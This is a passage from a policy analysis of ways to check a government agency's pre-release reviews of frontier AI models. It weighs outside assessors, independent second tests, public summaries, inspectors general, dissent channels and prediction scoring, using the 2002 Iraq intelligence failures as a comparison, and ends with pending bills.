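| Federally funded research centres as assessors | Faulty tests and unsupported technical claims | Extra time and money, and ties to the defence department |
| Unclassified summaries | Unequal treatment, long delays and missing reasons | Little help with technical mistakes |
| Duplicate testing by UK AISI | Problems with one team's tools, settings or loyalties | Requires access, and shared tests repeat shared errors |
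| Inspectors general and congressional committees | Pressure, conflicts of interest and ignored evidence | Usually slow, and dependent on access to records |
| Dissent channels | Doubts that somebody inside already has | Risk to careers, and readers may ignore the dissent |
| Scoring past judgements | Habitual exaggeration or complacency | Needs many clear predictions |

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts, assess the evaluations. It suggests four that already do AI and cybersecurity work, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way. The centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, which answers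 the objection that outsiders lack them. They also take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

These centres take money from the government, however, and the proposal counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would speed up the work but could make a centre reluctant to embarrass its sponsor. The Iraqi case suggests another weakness. Oak Ridge, itself a federally funded research centre, made a sound technical finding on the tubes, but the CIA was free to give it little weight. Assessors would therefore do more good if their conclusions went directly to the White House and Congress alongside the NSA's.

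A second assessor is more useful if it uses its own test. Suppose, as an invented example, that NSA wrongly classifies 10 models in 100, and that the benchmark causes half of these mistakes. A second team with the same benchmark would repeat those five, so comparing the two teams' results would miss at least five errors. If the second team used a different test and also made 10 mistakes in 100, independently of NSA's, both would be wrong about the same model only about once in 100. They would disagree about 18 models, and somebody would have to investigate each one, so a second opinion takes more work than just running the second test.

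UK AISI could provide such an opinion, because it has its own staff and experience and does not answer to the White House. Allies showed some independence in 2002. British assessors agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge after some changes, but noted that they had no definitive evidence of a nuclear purpose. But Western services had shared so many reports from the same sources that their agreement on Iraq's weapons looked better founded than it was. The cyber range that CAISI and UK AISI share creates a milder version of this problem.

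Britain's access to new American models is already uncertain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the unpublished framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the administration has given up one of the cheapest available checks on its own work, since Britain already pays for the testing.

Publishing a summary has few drawbacks. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, with prompt notice and a stated reason whenever it restricts one. A company could then see whether its reviews took twice as long as its rivals'. But somebody independent should compare the summary with the secret original. In 2002 officials wrote a public paper on Iraq alongside the classified estimate. When they tried to reconcile the two, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the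 public version of the estimate's main judgements, which made the judgements sound more certain.

Developers can find some errors if NSA tells them its reasons. A company would quickly notice, for example, that the testers had used the wrong version of its model. De Mooy proposes a written explanation, with only narrow redactions for security, and an appeal to another part of government. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Companies will appeal restrictions more often than findings that their models are safe, so appeals would mostly correct false alarms.

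Inspectors general and congressional committees are better placed to find pressure or a conflict of interest, because they can read internal messages and question staff. But they work slowly. The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people over a year and reported 16 months after the invasion of Iraq. An AI model may be out of date in that time. A clearance also does not guarantee access, as the White House refused to let the committee see the president's daily intelligence briefings on Iraq. De Mooy suggests that if the reviewing authority fails to report, it should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures should end the programme unless Congress renews it.

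Dissent is faster because it can accompany the original judgement. The State and Energy departments recorded their disagreements in the 2002 estimate, and they were closer to the truth about the tubes than the majority. But important doubts were easy to miss. The agencies' admission that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War was on page 13 of about 90 pages. For AI, CISA or the National Cyber Director could attach a one-page objection to a designation, with a note on who has the most relevant expertise. It is not publicly known whether their objections are recorded at all.

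Some people will not dissent even under a good procedure. In an April 2004 survey, 23 per cent of the CIA's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. The figure was only 17 per cent in the centre that worked on Iraqi weapons, so the problem existed across the whole directorate.

Scoring requires NSA to write down predictions that can turn out to be wrong, such as "this model will find a serious flaw in a major browser within six months". Suppose it makes ten predictions, gives each an 80 per cent chance, and six come true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 12 per cent of the time, so the result proves little. If 30 out of 50 came true, the chance of doing that badly would be about one in a thousand. NSA probably judges too few models in a year to reach 50 predictions quickly, so it would need to make several for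 each model. It would also have to allow for its own influence, since a warning that leads a company to repair its browser may stop the prediction from coming true.

None of these remedies would help much with a danger the benchmark leaves out. De Mooy warns that important abilities increasingly come from several models working together and sharing tools, while the review examines each model separately. A second team would also miss this if it accepted the same definition of what to test. One of the commission's troublesome teams might be the best protection, because its members could challenge that definition.

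### Bills and official responses

Conner reported on 13 October that the administration had still not published its framework. He also wrote the Center for American Progress's criticism, so the two articles should not count as independent support for each other. He wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. By 13 October, several senators had written to the administration to ask about the framework. There appears to be no public reply to the senators or to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal.

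Several bills would add some outside scrutiny. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Center for American Progress describes two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the government's power to restrict models. Public descriptions of Gottheimer and Lawler's bill for compulsory NSA reviews mention no outside assessor, so an NSA error would have greater consequences and be no easier to find.
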